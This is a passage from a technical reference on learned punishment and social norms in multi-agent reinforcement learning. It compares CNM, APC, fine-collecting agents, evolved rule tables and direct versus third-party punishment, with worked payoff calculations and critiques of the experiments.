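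The second possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. Once free riders disappear, the classifier no longer receives examples of them, and further training may overwrite what it learned about them. If an agent later free rides, the classifier doesn't recognize it as an offense.

Vinitsky and colleagues could not determine which cause was responsible. The tests below are suggestions original to this reference. Experimenters would need to save images of free riders and cooperators from early in training and show them to the classifier at intervals.

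| Test | If stray punishment is the cause | If forgetting is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Output for saved images of free riders | Stays high at first | Falls or becomes erratic |
| Output for saved images of cooperators | Rises past 0.5 | Stays low at first |
| Which comes first | More zaps on cooperators | More unpunished free riding |
| Leaving improbable zaps out of the record | Returns stay high | Returns still fall |

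The last test is possible because the policy assigns a probability to every action. An experimenter could leave out any zap to which the policy gave less than, say, a 5% chance. This would remove most of the accidental zaps without giving the classifier any new examples of free riding.

Mixing old examples into each new batch is a more obvious remedy and might be a good solution, but it would not distinguish between the two causes because it would address both. The classifier would again train on examples of free riders, and the average rate of zapping would rise so that cooperators stayed below it. Vinitsky and colleagues also suggest adding terms to the loss that keep some behaviors approved and others disapproved. This might prevent the classifier from approving every zap, but would not ensure that the classifier disapproved of the right behavior.

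The freeze also limits what the stability results show. Balanced accuracy stayed fairly high after the classifiers stopped learning, so agents continued to punish in much the same way. But they were still earning pseudorewards for agreeing with a classifier that could no longer change. The stable groups therefore show that agents can follow a fixed rule for hundreds of millions of steps. In the clean-up run without a freeze, where the group kept relearning the rule from its own punishments, the rule did not last.

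### Private punishments and smaller pseudorewards

The other two variations also used the clean-up game, where smaller groups made experiments faster. Each run of the clean-up game took a day on 16 GPUs and 800 CPUs, and a run of the planting game took two days.

In one variation, agents had no access to the public record and learned only from sanctions they experienced themselves. Their collective return was higher than the baseline's but lower than that of agents with the full record. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the shortfall to fewer examples, which made each agent's version of the norm noisier and slower to form.

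These agents still had a good deal of help, because when one was sanctioned, its classifier received the image that the sanctioning agent had seen. Vinitsky and colleagues describe this as assuming that an agent can put itself in its punisher's place. A real self-driving car would have to reconstruct the other driver's view or obtain the footage. The experiment therefore shows that agents can manage with less shared data, but leaves open whether they can manage without any.

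In the other variation, the reward for an endorsed zap and the penalty for an unendorsed one were both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could now profit from an unendorsed zap if it won an extra apple. Collective return fell slightly but stayed above the baseline.

This is some evidence that CNM doesn't depend on precise settings. However, the new values changed both the size of the penalty and its ratio to the reward, so the experiment can't show whether either matters separately. It also tested only one new pair of values in one game.

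A further control would help explain the gain. Experimenters could give every agent in one group the same fixed classifier with arbitrary outputs, and give each agent in another group a different one. If only the first group did as well as CNM, the benefit would come mainly from sharing a rule, and learning that rule from the record would add little. If both groups did well, a motive to punish might be enough without agreement about whom to punish.

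### What a stable norm means in theory

A Nash equilibrium is a stable arrangement in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A correlated equilibrium is a broader concept in which players first receive signals, which may be related to one another, and each signal suggests an action. Following the suggestion must be every player's best choice, given that the others follow theirs. A traffic light is the standard example.

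Gintis argues in *Social norms as choreography* that social norms are better understood as the devices that send such signals. The players then need only common prior beliefs, which Gintis attributes to a shared culture. The public record in CNM plays a comparable role, because all the classifiers learn from the same evidence. But when the signals carry perfect information, Gintis needs to assume only that people obey a norm when they lose nothing by doing so. CNM agents give up time and food to punish, so they need the pseudoreward as well.

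*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates a 2019 theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay in the language of reinforcement learning. Unlike this reference, the theory defines a norm as a rule for acting on a signal together with a belief about how the other player will act. A norm is consistent if its rule is the best response to another player who follows the same norm. It is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different norm would earn less and die out. Every evolutionarily stable norm is consistent.

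Puelma Touzel's example is a game in which two drivers approach an intersection. If both stop, each gets 3. If one goes and the other stops, the first gets 3.5 and the second gets 1. If both go, they crash and get nothing. Suppose that a light shows red to both drivers a third of the time, and otherwise shows green to one of them and red to the other. The following figures are calculated from these payoffs:

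- A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop. Going gives 3.5 and stopping gives 3.
- A driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping gives 2 on average and going gives 1.75.

Following the light is therefore the best choice for both, and it gives them 2.5 on average. Without a light, they can average at most about 2.33 by each choosing at random.

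More than one norm can be stable in this game. The opposite rule, going on red and stopping on green, is also stable if the light shows red to both drivers only 10% of the time. Drivers who follow it earn about 2.03 on average, compared with 2.33 under the usual rule, but no driver gains by switching alone. A group that settles on it is in much the same position as the groups that planted blue.

Puelma Touzel cites CNM as an experimental counterpart to this theory. The results fit the theory in that the groups' planting settled down, different groups settled on different colors, and agents that deviated were more likely to get zapped. But they don't show that deviating lowered an agent's reward, since a free rider might get zapped more often and still earn more by spending more time eating.

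An experimenter could test this by keeping fifteen trained agents fixed and retraining the sixteenth to earn as much as possible. If retraining found no better policy, the group would be close to an equilibrium. Running the test with and without the pseudoreward would also show whether enforcement is worthwhile only because of that extra reward. To test evolutionary stability, the experimenter could replace two or three agents in a red-planting group with agents from a blue-planting one and see whether the newcomers or the remaining agents earned more.

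The theory also leaves out much of what makes CNM difficult. Its main version has two players and a traffic light that works the same way whatever the drivers do. In an appendix, Puelma Touzel lets the signals come from what the population did in the previous round, which is closer to a classifier that learns from the group's own zaps. That version is built so that following the signal is stable. The theory doesn't model a network that forgets, so it doesn't predict the collapse that Vinitsky and colleagues saw when their classifiers kept learning.

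### When circumstances change

Vinitsky and colleagues present CNM as a method for agents that keep learning while in use, with no separate training phase. Freezing the classifiers partly undermines this aim, because the researchers chose when to freeze them by watching an unfrozen run until balanced accuracy passed 90%. In the clean-up game, they tried two stopping points and chose the earlier one. Agents learning in the real world would need a way to detect when their own classifiers were ready to freeze.

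Changing a habit is slow even without a freeze. *Model-free conventions* compares its agents to two rowers who have learned to row together by trial and error. If the wind changes, they have to learn again, whereas people who understood the situation could agree on a new stroke at once. After the freeze, a CNM agent's policy continues to learn slowly in this way, but its classifier stops learning.

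Suppose a disease stops blue berries from ripening after a group has settled on blue. The agents' ordinary rewards would now favor another color, such as red. But the classifiers would continue to label zaps at anyone who planted red as approved, and each such zap would earn a pseudoreward of 0.2. The group might switch anyway, because the pseudorewards are small compared with the value of a berry and agents might abandon punishment altogether. However, the agents could not learn to enforce red, so a group that switched would have no protection against agents that went on planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

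A frozen classifier will also classify behavior it has never seen. If the designers added a yellow berry, each classifier would give some output for a yellow agent, and the 0.5 threshold would turn that output into a reward or a penalty for zapping that agent. Before the freeze, the shared record would tend to bring the classifiers into agreement, but afterwards the sixteen classifiers could disagree about yellow and the agents would have no way to resolve it.

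## Other ways to decide whom to punish

CNM agents punish whatever their group already tends to punish, so they can settle on a bad rule, and a frozen classifier can't correct it. In other designs, an agent may punish actions that reduce its own reward, or punish because it collects the fine. A whole group may also apply a table of rules selected for its effect on the group's payoff.

### A judge trained on harm

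Tang and colleagues introduced Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC) in May 2026. Each APC agent has a judge, a neural network that learns which action by another agent would leave its owner with the least reward. Once the judge has learned this, it stops changing, and the agent trains its policy. After each action by a neighbor *j* within view, agent *i* does the following:

1. Its judge gives each action that *j* could have taken a probability σ. More harmful actions get higher probabilities.
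2. If the action *j* actually took has a probability above 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions, agent *i* counts it as a defection.
3. A random draw decides whether agent *i* punishes. The chance of punishing falls if earlier punishment of *j* has not worked.
4. If agent *i* punishes, it pays *wc* and *j* loses *wδ*, where *c* is the full cost, δ is the full fine and *w* is the intensity, between 0 and 1.

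An agent needs only its own reward and the actions it can see, which is much less than CNM's public record. The judge learns by maximizing

E[−rᵢ] + βH(σ)

Here rᵢ is agent *i*'s reward from the environment on the same step, averaged over actions drawn from σ. H(σ) is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even, and β sets its weight. The intensity of a punishment is then

w = σ(aⱼ) / maxₐ σ(a) if σ(aⱼ) > 1/|A|, and 0 otherwise.

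A judge that maximized this objective exactly would make σ(a) proportional to exp(−rᵢ(a)/β), a standard result for objectives of this form. The intensity for a defection would therefore be exp(−d/β), where *d* is agent *i*'s reward from the defection minus the lowest reward *i* could get from any action available to *j* (derived here).

Tang and colleagues tested this grading in a public goods game with two small partial contributions. The judge gave free riding an intensity of 1, the smaller contribution 0.79, the larger one 0.70, and a full contribution 0. In a hunting game, it gave intensities of 1, 0.54 and 0.36 to three versions of the same selfish act, in order of harm.

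However, the formula measures harm only relative to the worst available action. Suppose a neighbor has two possible actions, and one leaves agent *i* just 0.01 worse off than the other. With β at 0.3, the judge gives them probabilities of 0.508 and 0.492. The worse action's probability is above one half and is also the maximum, so that action gets the full fine (calculated here). Requiring a minimum level of harm for a fine would prevent this.

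### Giving up on punishment that doesn't work

To set the chance of punishing, agent *i* divides time into windows of equal length and records fₛ, the frequency with which *j* defected in window *s*. Punishment counts as ineffective in a window if

fₛ ≥ ε, and either fₛ ≥ fₛ₋₁ or |fₛ − f̄ₛ| < ε

where f̄ₛ is the average over earlier windows and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, defection is still noticeable and has either not fallen since the last window or stayed close to its past average. The chance of punishing in window *m* is

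p = 1 − (ineffective windows from 1 to m − 1) / (m − 1)

Windows 0 and 1 count as effective by default.

If an opponent keeps defecting at a constant rate, *p* is 1 in windows 0 to 2, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Over the first hundred windows, the agent delivers about seven windows' worth of punishment (the values of *p* and this total are calculated here). If the opponent's defections fall steadily to almost nothing, *p* stays at 1, but few defections remain to punish.

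The rule doesn't establish that punishment caused a change. It also counts a window as a failure if the random draw prevented any punishment in it. An opponent that defects at random with a constant probability will defect more often than in the previous window about half the time, so *p* should fall to one half or lower.

### The fine that makes contributing worthwhile

Tang and colleagues analyze a public goods game with five agents, each of which can contribute 1 to a pot. The game multiplies the pot by 3 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution. If every other agent fines a free rider, contributing is better than free riding when

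0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0, or δ > 0.1.

The cost *c* doesn't appear because an agent pays to punish others whether or not it contributes itself.

In simulations that varied δ and *c* in steps of 0.1, all agents cooperated at any cost up to 1.4 if δ was at least 0.3. With δ at 0.2, they all cooperated only if *c* was 0.4 or less. These results match the theory at low cost, but at high cost the fine has to be more than twice the theoretical minimum, even though cost plays no part in the theory. Tang and colleagues still call the results "highly consistent" with the theory, and suggest that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is small.

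The adaptive probability might explain why. The condition above assumes that agents always punish. If they punish with probability *p*, contributing is worthwhile only if 4*p*δ is more than 0.4, so *p* has to be above 0.1/δ. When free riding doesn't decline, *p* falls on the schedule above, and contributing stops being worthwhile:

| Fine δ | Lowest useful *p* | Windows before *p* falls that low |
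|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 8 |

High costs could slow learning enough to use up this time. With *c* at 1.4, an agent surrounded by four free riders loses up to 5.6 per round by punishing them, so its reward varies by far more than the 0.4 it gains by contributing when δ is 0.2. This explanation and its figures are this reference's own. Repeating the simulations with *p* fixed at 1 would test the explanation.

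### Results in four spatial games

Tang and colleagues also trained APC agents in four grid games, setting *c* equal to δ in each.

| Game | Agents | Conflict | δ and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Any coin gives 1, but taking the other agent's color costs that agent 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a pile of snow gives everyone 6 and costs the agent that clears it 4 | 2.1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | A stag gives 10 shared points but needs two hunters, while one agent can hunt a hare for 1 | 0.4 |
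| Foraging | 12 | Some agents can take a forbidden berry worth 4, which permanently cuts the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 |

The experimenters chose each fine to cancel the gain from defecting. In Snowdrift, for example, an agent saves 4 by leaving a pile of snow for somebody else to clear, and two other agents can outweigh that by each imposing a fine of 2.1. The judges learned which acts were harmful, but the experimenters needed to know the payoffs to set the fines.

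APC did best overall, followed by D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards with one another's. D3C did well in the first three games but did worse than ordinary independent learners in Foraging. In the stag hunt, D3C agents often waited until the last few steps to hunt. An agent that hunted early left the game and missed its share of later catches.

Two further experiments removed parts of APC. One replaced the trained judge with a randomly initialized network, and the other fixed the probability of punishing at 1.

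| Total environment reward | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained judge | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Probability fixed at 1 | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Snowdrift with six piles. Clearing all six would give four agents a total of 120 (calculated here), so APC's score is almost perfect. With untrained judges, the groups earned the equivalent of only one or two cleared piles. In the stag hunt, groups with untrained judges earned the equivalent of about one hare in 70 episodes. They hardly hunted, perhaps because arbitrary fines had made every action look risky.

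Fixing the probability made almost no difference when APC agents trained together, because they learn to stop defecting and leave little to punish. It did matter against opponents programmed to always defect. Full APC soon punished them less, while agents with a fixed probability kept giving up reward to punish them. The adaptive probability therefore keeps agents from wasting reward on futile punishment, but there is no evidence in these results that it helps the group cooperate.

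APC's scores add up environment rewards but leave out fines and the reward agents lose by punishing, unlike the collective return used for CNM. In Snowdrift, one full-strength punishment lowers the group's total reward by 4.2, while clearing a pile raises it by 20. Leaving out these losses probably changes the final scores little if agents rarely punish by then, but it makes the learning curves overstate how well groups did early on.

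### Which version of CNM did the comparison use?

In Tang and colleagues' Coin Game experiments, both agents in a baseline labeled CNM came to punish every action, earned little and never learned to collect coins. The researchers attribute this to the agents pursuing pseudorewards and neglecting the game.

This is weak evidence about the original CNM, because it's unclear what Tang and colleagues implemented. They cite Yaman and colleagues for this baseline, but that model has no learned classifier or pseudoreward. Its agents also can't choose whether to punish, so they could not have learned to punish everything. The name and the pseudoreward match the design of Vinitsky and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues don't cite that work. They also don't describe a classifier, state whether it stopped learning, or give the size of the pseudoreward.

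If each punishment reduced a baseline agent's reward by 1.1, as it did for APC agents, punishing everything would be worthwhile only if each punishment earned a pseudoreward above 1.1. Vinitsky and colleagues used 0.2 in one game and 1 in the other. With two players, each agent's classifier would also have only one other agent's punishments to learn from, or two agents' if it included its own. The result is plausible, because punishing everything can be self-confirming under one version of the classifier's loss. But it comes from an unspecified variant in a two-player game, so it doesn't show how the published design behaves in a group of sixteen.

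### Letting the punisher keep the fine

Another baseline comes from *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021). The game pairs agents at random on each step. Each agent chooses its own move and can also name a move to penalize. If its partner makes that move, the partner pays it a fine. For instance, an agent that cooperates and names defection collects the fine only if its partner defects.

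This gives agents a selfish reason to punish. In a game with 16 agents, agents that could penalize earned more late in training than agents that could not, whatever the mix. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90% came to cooperate when fines were available, while cooperation was low and unstable without them.

The agents can name a move to punish without first seeing a wrong, so they are in effect betting on what their partners will do. In the two-player version, where the best fine was 2, two agents that cooperate and name defection each earn 1. If one of them still cooperated but named cooperation instead, it would collect the fine as well and earn 3. Fining cooperation therefore becomes more profitable as others cooperate more reliably.

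Some agents found this opportunity. In the 64-agent game with a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and named defection, about 10 cooperated and named cooperation, and about 4 defected and named cooperation. The following figures are calculated from those counts:

| Late in training | Contributors | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 60 | 4 |
| Fines received per step, all agents together | 13 | 3 |
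| Chance that one agent gets a fine on a given step | 22% | 79% |

Most fines were therefore misdirected, but contributing was still by far the safer choice. It lowered an agent's expected fines by roughly 90 points per step and took only about 1 point to do. Each fine moves points from one agent to another, so misdirected punishment doesn't change the group's total, which can look excellent even when most fines fall on contributors.

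The 50 agents that named defection would also have earned far more by naming cooperation, about 150 points per step on average instead of about 10. The pattern is therefore not an equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in their analysis of the two-player game either, and suggest that learning may have settled because agents explored less as training went on. If the agents resumed exploring, more of them would presumably learn to fine contributors.

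Tang and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to assume punishers profit directly. In their tests, agents trained with this method neglected the game's own rewards and did worse than independent learners in Snowdrift, the stag hunt and Foraging. This fits the incentives above, because an agent can earn fines by predicting its neighbors without doing useful work.

### Rules selected for the group's payoff

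In Yaman and colleagues' model, agents must follow a shared table of rules, which a search process adjusts to raise the group's payoff. Each rule sets how much an agent in one role must give to, or take from, a neighbor in another role. An agent keeps the points it takes, as in Schmid and colleagues' design.

In the model's main game, agents sit on a grid and each interacts with its eight neighbors. An agent can forage, hunt, clean or serve as a soldier. Hunting brings a larger reward than foraging but works only if enough neighbors hunt too. Cleaners remove waste and soldiers stop attacks, which protects their neighbors' food, but neither role brings any reward. Without sanctions, all the agents learned to forage.

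Where nothing threatened the settlement, a single rule was enough to make everyone hunt. In some runs hunters took points from foragers, and in others foragers gave points to hunters. Where waste built up, one search found two rules:

- a hunter takes 1.45 from each neighboring forager
- a hunter gives 0.60 to each neighboring cleaner

The search process should favor tables that avoid misdirected punishment, since penalizing useful work will usually lower the group's payoff. But a whole group must learn under each proposed table before the search can compare them. The search can also fail. When it penalized complicated tables in two versions of a second game, about herders sharing a pasture, only 4 of 30 searches in one version and 7 of 30 in the other found rules that kept the pasture productive. Average payoffs were higher without that penalty.

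In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tried a similar approach with language-model agents. Six agents played a public goods game with no written rules, with rules they proposed and voted on, or with rules found beforehand by an evolutionary search. The evolved rules told agents to contribute everything and to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

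In 30 deliberation runs across three games, the agents never proposed costly punishment by other agents. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a group's reluctance to sanction its own members. However, one of their sample rules from deliberation is a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents did consider penalties but gave no agent the job of imposing them. All the runs used the same language model, and another might behave differently.

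The evolved rules did best under the conditions the search had selected them for. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier on the pot without changing these rules. Their score combines productivity, survival and harm.

| Multiplier | No written rules | Rules from deliberation | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

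At a multiplier of 0.75, six agents that each contribute 10 tokens turn 60 tokens into 45. The evolved rules still required them to contribute and to punish anyone who refused. Selecting rules for the group's payoff therefore protects a group only while conditions stay similar, and a group that can't revise its rules has the same problem as one with frozen classifiers.

### Punishment that nobody chooses

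The four designs motivate the punisher in different ways:

| Design | Basis for punishing | Does the policy choose to punish? | Punisher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNM | Prediction of what the group punishes | Yes | Pseudoreward |
| Schmid and colleagues | Guess at the partner's move | Yes | The fine |
| Yaman and colleagues | Shared table of rules | No | The fine |
| APC | Harm to the punisher | No | None |

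An APC agent's policy doesn't control whether it punishes, so second-order free riding is impossible. In the public goods game with δ and *c* at 0.7, free riding saves an agent 0.4, so a fine from one other agent is enough to deter it. If agents could turn off their own punishment, each would save 0.7 for every free rider it ignored, and free riding would still be deterred as long as one other agent kept punishing (calculated here). Each agent would therefore prefer to leave punishment to the others.

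Yaman and colleagues openly make the same assumption, that punishment is compulsory. They justify it by supposing a further norm that requires people to punish as their group does, and they cite laboratory and field studies of people as support. Tang and colleagues present APC as free of assumptions about the environment, but compulsory punishment is also a strong assumption, at least when agents have different owners who could turn punishment off to save money.

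There is still some justification for not letting agents choose when to punish. One of Tang and colleagues' baselines gave each agent a separate punishment network, trained to maximize the group's total reward. This objective removed the selfish incentive to avoid punishing, yet the networks failed to learn a useful policy in any of the four spatial games. This suggests that learning when to punish is difficult even without second-order free riding.

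Tang and colleagues' comparisons don't show how much of APC's success comes from the judge and how much from automatic punishment, because none of the other methods they tested punished automatically. Two more experiments would separate the two effects. One would keep APC's judge but let the policy decide whether to act on its judgments. The other would keep punishment automatic but replace the judge with a CNM classifier.

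### Harm to oneself and breach of a norm

In APC, each agent's judge detects actions that leave that agent worse off. In the public goods game, this is nearly the same as detecting a breach of the group's norm, because a free rider lowers every other agent's payoff by the same 0.6. The judges should therefore agree, although they share no information.

In a commons game, labels based on immediate reward changes would often disagree with any sensible norm. If a neighbor eats the apple an agent was about to eat, the agent immediately loses a reward, so its judge may label a permissible act as defection. If the neighbor eats the last apple in a distant patch, nobody's reward changes on that step, so the judge has nothing to learn from. The delayed effects of pollution in Clean Up would cause the same problem. Tang and colleagues' four games mostly avoid it because actions affect other agents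 immediately or almost immediately.

A judge could use expected future reward instead. Kong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on APC, used such a judge to decide whom to reward. It estimates agent *i*'s future reward Q given what everyone did, then subtracts the average over what *j* might have done. Agent *i* then gives *j* this share of its reward:

w = [Q(actual) − average Q] / [(N − 1)(highest Q − lowest Q)]

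N is the number of agents, and the highest and lowest Q are those that *j* could have caused.

Suppose that in a group of four, Q is 6 if *j* helps and 0 if it doesn't. If agent *i* expected help with a probability of 25%, the average Q is 1.5, and *j* gets a quarter of *i*'s reward if it helps. If *i* expected help with a probability of 90%, *j* gets only about 3% (both shares are calculated here), so reliable helpers earn smaller gifts. Kong and colleagues set negative results to zero, so a harmful neighbor gets no gift and no punishment.

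*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also uses expected returns to judge behavior, but lets the policy learn how to respond. Each agent keeps a balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it. Its pseudoreward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on the other agent's expected return. If the balance is −3, an action that lowers the other agent's expected return by 2 gives a pseudoreward of 6, and one that raises it by 2 gives a pseudoreward of −6. The agent therefore learns to help agents that have helped it and harm agents that have harmed it.

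None of these methods would give a group a common rule when its members' interests differ. In the planting game, an agent that prefers red berries loses future reward when another agent replants a red bush as green, and an agent that prefers green gains. If each agent judged by its own expected reward, the two halves of the group would punish each other for planting. CNM groups can settle on one color and enforce it together, though it may be a color that nobody prefers. An agent that judges only by harm to itself also has no reason to punish harm to others.

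## Direct punishment, third-party punishment and reputation

Groups can also rely on bystanders to punish. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) compared this third-party punishment with direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own interaction partner.

### The game and the price of punishing

Groups of five agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Dasgupta and Musolesi set out the payoffs in an earlier version of the study, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023). Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Defecting therefore raises an agent's payoff by 1 point and lowers its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does.

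Dasgupta and Musolesi tested six combinations, pairing direct punishment, third-party punishment or both with either partner selection or random matching. They ran each combination 20 times for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, every agent gets a partner for ten rounds. With partner selection, agents choose their partners by reputation, and a chosen agent can't refuse. Each round ends with a chance to punish. Under direct punishment the two players judge each other, and under third-party punishment two randomly drawn outsiders each judge one player.

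Each agent has separate deep Q-networks for choosing a partner, playing and punishing. The punishment network receives only the two players' most recent actions as input.

When an agent punishes another, the punisher loses 10 points and the target loses 3. If the target had defected, the environment also gives the punisher a reward of 7 points in one version and 12 in the other, similar to the bounty in the berry experiment.

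| Punishment | Punisher's points | Target's points | Group's points | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, payment of 7 | −10 + 7 = −3 | −3 | −6 | +2 |
| Correct, payment of 12 | −10 + 12 = +2 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Misdirected | −10 | −3 | −13 | −3 |

Each agent's reputation is a single running total that rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and falls by 1 when it defects. Every agent can see every other agent's total, and the totals are always accurate.

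These payoffs determine how much punishment a group needs (the figures here are this reference's own). Defecting gains 1 point and being punished loses 3, so cooperating is worthwhile in a single round if a defector's probability of being punished exceeds a cooperator's by at least 1/3. For example, cooperating is worthwhile if the judge punishes 40% of defectors and no cooperators, but not if it punishes 80% of defectors and 60% of cooperators. Where both kinds of punishment are available, each player faces two judges, so a gap of 1/6 is enough.

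### When correct punishment loses points

With the payment of 7, none of the six combinations learned to cooperate. Agents stopped punishing, and then nearly all of them defected. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that partner selection and reputation are not enough to overcome second-order free riding.

In principle, reputation could have made up for the points lost by punishing. A punisher loses 3 points for a correct punishment, while being chosen as a partner by one more cooperator brings ten extra rounds worth up to 30 points. But this benefit arrives only in a later episode, and a separate network decides whether to punish. Unless training credits that network with rewards from much later games, it learns only that punishing loses points. Agents also had little reason to expect the benefit, because even with the reward of 12, populations learned to choose cooperators but showed no general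 preference for punishers.

The failure is still surprising, because partner selection can produce cooperation without any punishment. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues used the same payoffs in populations of 30 agents that could choose a new partner every round. Over 90% of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation.

The two studies define an agent's record differently, which may explain the contrast. Leung and colleagues' agents remember only the last action they know another agent took, so a single defection turns a good record into a bad one. Dasgupta and Musolesi chose a lifetime total because an agent could fake a good record based on one action by cooperating occasionally. But with a lifetime total, an agent with a reputation of 1,000 that defects once still has 999, so it can exploit its partners for a long time before anyone avoids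 it. Training length might also matter, since mutual cooperation began to dominate in Leung and colleagues' populations only after about 12,500 episodes.

### Six combinations with a profitable payment

With the payment of 12, every combination learned to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi present most of the levels as curves, so the table ranks the populations by their levels at the end of training.

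| Punishment | Cooperation | Misdirected punishment | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest, with small swings | Stopped | Second highest |
| Direct, with partner selection | Slightly higher, with about 10% still defecting | Stopped | Highest |
| Third-party | High | Continued | Lower than direct |
| Third-party, with partner selection | High, but slightly slower to develop | Continued | Lower than direct |
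| Both kinds | Highest and fastest | Continued | Lowest |
| Both kinds, with partner selection | Highest, but slightly slower to develop | Continued | Lowest |

In populations with direct punishment, defection stayed common until about episode 350. At first, these populations punished more than any others, and for the first 185 episodes they had the smallest share of correct punishments. From about episode 140 they learned that punishing defectors increased their reward, and by about episode 265 all their punishments were correct. Cooperation then rose quickly. By episode 475 these populations punished less than any others.

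In third-party populations, correct punishment was more common from the start and cooperation rose sooner. These populations had the highest total reward until episode 412, but they never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that many agents met too few defectors to learn who was worth punishing.

Under direct punishment, partner selection made cooperation slightly higher and steadier, and agents chose partners that punished correctly more often than in any other combination. Without partner selection, cooperation fluctuated slightly after episode 750 as some agents began to free ride and others resumed punishing.

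### Why less cooperation can earn more

A misdirected punishment reduces the group's total by 13 points, while an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating adds only 2 points per round. One such mistake therefore cancels the gain from six or seven rounds of that agent's cooperation.

In an episode, five pairs play ten rounds each, making 50 games. Together these games are worth 300 points if everyone cooperates and 100 if everyone defects. These figures and the comparisons below were calculated for this reference, not measured in the experiment.

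| Population in one episode | Points from games | Punishments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 10% of moves are defections | 280 | 10 correct | 270 |
| Third-party, full cooperation | 300 | 2 misdirected | 274 |
| Third-party, full cooperation | 300 | 3 misdirected | 261 |
| Both kinds, full cooperation | 300 | 6 misdirected | 222 |

An episode has 100 chances to punish with one kind of punishment and 200 with both. A third-party population that cooperates perfectly thus falls behind the direct population if it punishes just 3% of cooperators. At the same rate of mistakes, having both kinds doubles the loss.

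The comparison also depends on counting the 12-point reward as part of the group's return. Dasgupta and Musolesi say this reward may come from inside or outside the agent. If it comes from inside, it is a pseudoreward, which the collective return used elsewhere in this reference would exclude. Every punishment, correct or not, would then reduce the group's return by 13 points. The direct population in the table would drop to 150 points, well below the third-party populations, and would keep its advantage only if it punished far fewer than ten times per episode. Direct populations did punish least, so they may still have the highest return, but the size of their advantage would change.

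### Why some agents keep defecting

According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, some defection persisted under direct punishment because agents punished less as defectors became rare, which gave the last defectors less reason to change.

However, deterrence depends on a defector's own chance of being punished, so a fall in total punishment doesn't by itself weaken it. If judges punished every defection, a defector would lose 3 points to gain 1, even if it were the only one left. That defection persisted suggests that many defections went unpunished or that some agents had stopped learning from the penalties.

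The published measures can't distinguish these explanations. They include the share of punishments that hit defectors, but not the share of defections that led to punishment. A population that punishes one defection in a hundred and never punishes a cooperator would score 100% for correct punishment.

The misdirected punishment in third-party populations can't explain their greater cooperation either, because punishing cooperators makes cooperating less attractive. These populations must have cooperated more despite it, perhaps because correct punishment began earlier.

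Agents in third-party populations also had the advantage of seeing their own and their partner's reputations when deciding whether to cooperate. Agents with only direct punishment did not see these. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each kind of population the inputs that worked best for it. This allows a fair comparison between the best versions of each, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from who does the punishing. A comparison with identical inputs would help answer that.

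### How much misdirected punishment was learned?

Some misdirected punishment may come from the training method. The punishment network acts at random at least 20% of the time, even at the end of training. Half of its random choices are punishments, so an agent that had learned to punish only defectors would still punish one cooperator in ten (calculated here).

This would make a fully cooperative population lose 130 of its 300 points per episode with one kind of punishment and 260 with both. The 40 points left with both kinds are less than half of what a population of defectors earns without punishment.

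The same random actions should occur under direct punishment, yet Dasgupta and Musolesi found that all punishment in that setting became correct. The curves may leave out random actions, or exploration may not have worked as described. Running the trained agents with exploration switched off would show how many cooperators they had learned to punish.

The share of correct punishments would also fall as cooperation spread, even if agents kept punishing defectors and cooperators at the same rates. For example, if agents punish 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, 90% of punishments are correct when half of players defect, 50% when 10% defect, and 16% when 2% defect (calculated here). The fall in this share in third-party populations is therefore weak evidence that agents were getting worse at judging whom to punish.

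This doesn't explain the early mistakes under direct punishment. Defection was common in those populations, so even random punishment would mostly have hit defectors. If those populations still had a lower share of correct punishments than populations with fewer defectors, their agents probably punished cooperators disproportionately often.

### Showing reputations to punishers

Dasgupta and Musolesi also tested a punishment network that received reputations as well as the players' latest moves. Defection took over under both kinds of punishment. Under direct punishment, cooperation was lowest when both the playing network and the punishment network received reputations.

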